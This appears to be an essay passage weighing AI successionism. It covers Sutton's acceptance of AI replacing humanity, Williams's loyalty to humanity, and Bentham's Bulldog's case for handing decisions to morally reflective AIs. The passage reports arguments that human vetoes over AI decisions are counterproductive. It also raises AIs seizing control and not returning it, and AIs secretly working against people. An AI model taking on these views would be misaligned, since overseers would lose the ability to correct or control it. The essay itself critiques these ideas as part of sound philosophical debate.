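Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as something alien and horrifying. Patel answered that kinship doesn't settle much. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He thought people should teach AI sound values, as good parents do, without planning its whole life. When Sutton asked whether everyone could agree on any values, Patel said probably not, but suggested honesty and a refusal to take part in harm as reasonable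 aims.

The comparison with parenthood is weakest on consent. Parents who decide to have a child don't normally harm their neighbours, but the developers of a successor would be deciding for more than eight billion people, most of whom don't regard the machine as their child. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary and calls this very important. Taken strictly, this condition would give every person on Earth a veto. Even if a majority vote were enough, supporters of a successor would have to persuade a public that, according to Vox, clearly objects to the idea.

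Children also don't usually replace their parents by killing them. Humanity could die out gently, if people had fewer and fewer children until the last ones died of old age. That would end a great deal that people care about, but nobody would be a victim in the way a murdered person is. The Wall Street Journal's interviewer, though, asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the extracts on Slashdot, he answers that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

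Every person dies eventually too, but that does not excuse murder. The objection to killing people is that they have plans, friends and a wish to go on living, all of which would matter just as much if people had no DNA and were made of silicon.

Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a 2023 conference in Toronto, Sutton proposed treating some advanced AIs more like citizens than tools and said it would be unethical to keep them as slaves. He thought humans and AIs could work together peacefully despite having different goals, as people do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that history offers virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. One counterexample is the moa, a group of giant flightless birds that had lived in New Zealand for millions of years. People arrived around 1300 and hunted them to extinction within about two centuries.

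### Loyalty to humanity

Some people would refuse to welcome machines as successors even if the machines were conscious, kind and better than humans in every way. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this attitude in his posthumous 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice".

Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans either matter or don't. He argues that things always matter to someone, and that people judge the world by human values. Sutton asks his listeners to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. On Williams's account, anyone who tries this will still be a person with human values, imagining how the universe would see things.

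Williams imagines that benevolent and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth. They study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never be much better unless they remove humans. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning convincing and want to help. Williams thinks the only question left to ask such people is which side they are on.

The usual charge against this attitude is *speciesism*, a word made famous by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that favouring one's own species is like favouring one's own race. Williams replies that the two differ. Racists have usually felt a need to back up their views with further claims, such as false ones about intelligence, because skin colour so obviously justifies nothing by itself. But most people think "she's a human being" is a good enough reason to pull a stranger out of a river.

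This reply depends on what people find obvious, which has changed before. In many societies, "he's one of us" once seemed to need no further support either. Singer has also objected that people ask "which side are you on?" during wars and ethnic conflicts, often to stop anyone from questioning the cause.

Loyalty may still be reasonable if it has limits. Parents may rescue their own child from a fire first, but they may not burn down a neighbour's house to keep the child warm. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to be replaced without justifying cruelty to machines that can suffer. This is enough to answer the successionists, who ask people to give up their own future. Morality doesn't normally demand that of anyone just because somebody else would make better use of it.

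Pope Leo XIV defends the place of humans on religious grounds. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Vox quoted in May 2026, he writes that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity in the age of AI, and that people have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Vox treats this as an example of a common view that people should use technology to relieve problems such as disease but not to augment the species.

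### Transformed humans

Vox objects to the Pope's position on the grounds that humans have never had a fixed nature to remain faithful to. Farming changed the shape of human jaws, and people in a million years will differ from people today, whatever anyone does about AI. A person could therefore be loyal to humanity and still welcome a successor, provided it grew out of humans instead of pushing them aside.

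Many people in Silicon Valley want a successor of this kind. Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" obscures them because it covers only those who want separate machines. Torres compares such machines to an invasive species on an island. Sam Altman, by contrast, has said people need to merge with machines, and he signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain so that someone can digitise it later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he says this carries risks.

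Torres distinguishes creating posthumans from letting them replace everybody else. Some people accept only the first, a position Torres calls the coexistence view and considers totally implausible. Torres sees no reason why posthumans would keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and would use land and energy that posthumans could put to other purposes.

A successor with no use for humans would be a real danger to them, but it might still let them live. People keep plenty of things that have no use, such as ruined abbeys and old dogs. The Earth also receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet to humans. Whether it would do so depends on what it cared about. People have not reliably left gorillas enough land, although gorillas need only a tiny part of the Earth's surface.

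Transformed humans would avoid some of the objections to separate machines. People who chose implants would have consented, and if the changes were gradual, there would be less doubt about whether the result was conscious. But they could not consent for anyone else. A biologist at the New York gathering thought AI should plan the merger of humans and machines, and said only a select group would make the transition. It would make little difference to everyone else whether the beings that displaced them had once been human.

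### AI that pursues the good

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a more careful case that people should eventually leave most important decisions to AI, because AI would make better ones. The argument doesn't depend on AIs being our children or the next stage of evolution. The pseudonymous author wrote it as a guest post while visiting Forethought, a research organisation.

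The argument begins with three advantages AI could have. Developers can try to make an AI as honest and compassionate as they like, whereas evolution shaped humans without regard for morality. AI could also be far more intelligent than humans and make decisions fast enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion.

A successor AI should keep reflecting on ethics instead of preserving today's values, because nearly every past society did things that now seem terrible. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything right, and suggests people may be badly wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals. Most future minds might be digital, and people might ignore them too.

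Mistakes about ethics could make the future much worse because ethical theories differ on what a good future is. Suppose one world contains 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and another contains 10 people with a welfare of 50 each. *Totalism* adds up everyone's welfare, so the first world scores 1,000 and the second 500. A *critical-level theory* adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a set level. If that level is 2, the first world scores −1,000 and the second 480. The better world under totalism is therefore worse than an empty world under the critical-level theory. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that one left to ordinary human decision-making would have less than a tenth of that.

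These figures are guesses, and people would have trouble checking the AI's answers. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no such program exists for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits this difficulty and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so each might prefer an AI that agreed with them.

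Bentham's Bulldog also rejects a permanent arrangement in which humans take advice from AI but keep the last word. Giving a beginner a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top player, would only make him play worse. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, while people who veto an AI's plan for their town may accept that the plan would work and still want a different kind of town.

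One route to a handover would be to give AIs political rights. If digital minds greatly outnumbered humans, they would then soon make nearly all decisions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would fit the liberal tradition of giving rights to everyone whose welfare matters. But that tradition developed for people, who can't copy themselves. If an AI could run a million copies of itself on polling day, one vote per mind would give power to whoever owned the most computers.

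The proposal includes many safeguards. Before any handover, people would need strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly working against them. The AI should have stable preferences but remain willing to change its mind for good reasons, and it should first prove itself on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Governments could require several leading models to agree on a plan, so that no single company's AI could impose its values. Humans could also keep the solar system and leave the AIs to decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people who oppose succession might accept that if they could be sure the AIs would honour the deal.

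### When is it better to wait?

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that handing power to AIs may be irreversible, but replies that leaving it with humans could be too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But the two cases differ because humans who keep control can still hand it over later, while AIs that have taken control might not give it back.

A small example with assumed numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a future under human control is worth 50 points, and a future under AI is worth 100 if the AI is conscious and has good values, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the AI has a 60 percent chance of meeting both conditions, and that fifty years of research would reveal whether it does.

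| Choice | If the AI is worthy (60%) | If it isn't (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Never hand over | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, then decide | 100 | 50 | 80 |

Waiting is better than handing over now or never handing over, because people can still hand over if they learn that the successor would turn out well and avoid the disaster if they learn that it would not. Someone who considered only the other two choices would hand over at once, since that beats never doing so. Waiting has a 20-point advantage over handing over now entirely because the handover is irreversible. If people could take back control as soon as they discovered a mistake, handing over now would also average about 80 points. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process by which humans could retake control, but it would help only if an AI that had turned out badly still obeyed the law.

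Research might not give a clear answer, especially about consciousness. If it gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 70 points. At 60 percent, waiting would be worth no more than handing over now. The case for waiting therefore depends on people studying the question in the meantime.

Waiting also carries risks. A nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy civilisation before anyone had decided. If research were perfect and an immediate handover would have removed this danger, waiting would still be the better choice as long as the chance of such a catastrophe was below 25 percent. People might also learn that the AI was worthy and still refuse to hand over, which is one reason Bentham's Bulldog is wary of efforts to prevent a handover in the short term. In the example, waiting would become the worse choice only if they refused more than two thirds of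 the time.

Delaying a handover to AI matters less than it may seem. AI could help to cure diseases while people remained in charge, so patients wouldn't have to wait for a handover. People who want to fill the galaxies with happy minds shouldn't be in a hurry either. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk to humanity's long-term future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

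The AIs could be harmed the most. If they were already conscious, billions of them might spend the fifty years of research in forced labour, which the example leaves out. People could reduce this harm by making fewer such systems until they knew more. But companies would have to give up some of the profits, and a country that waited would have to trust its rivals to wait as well.
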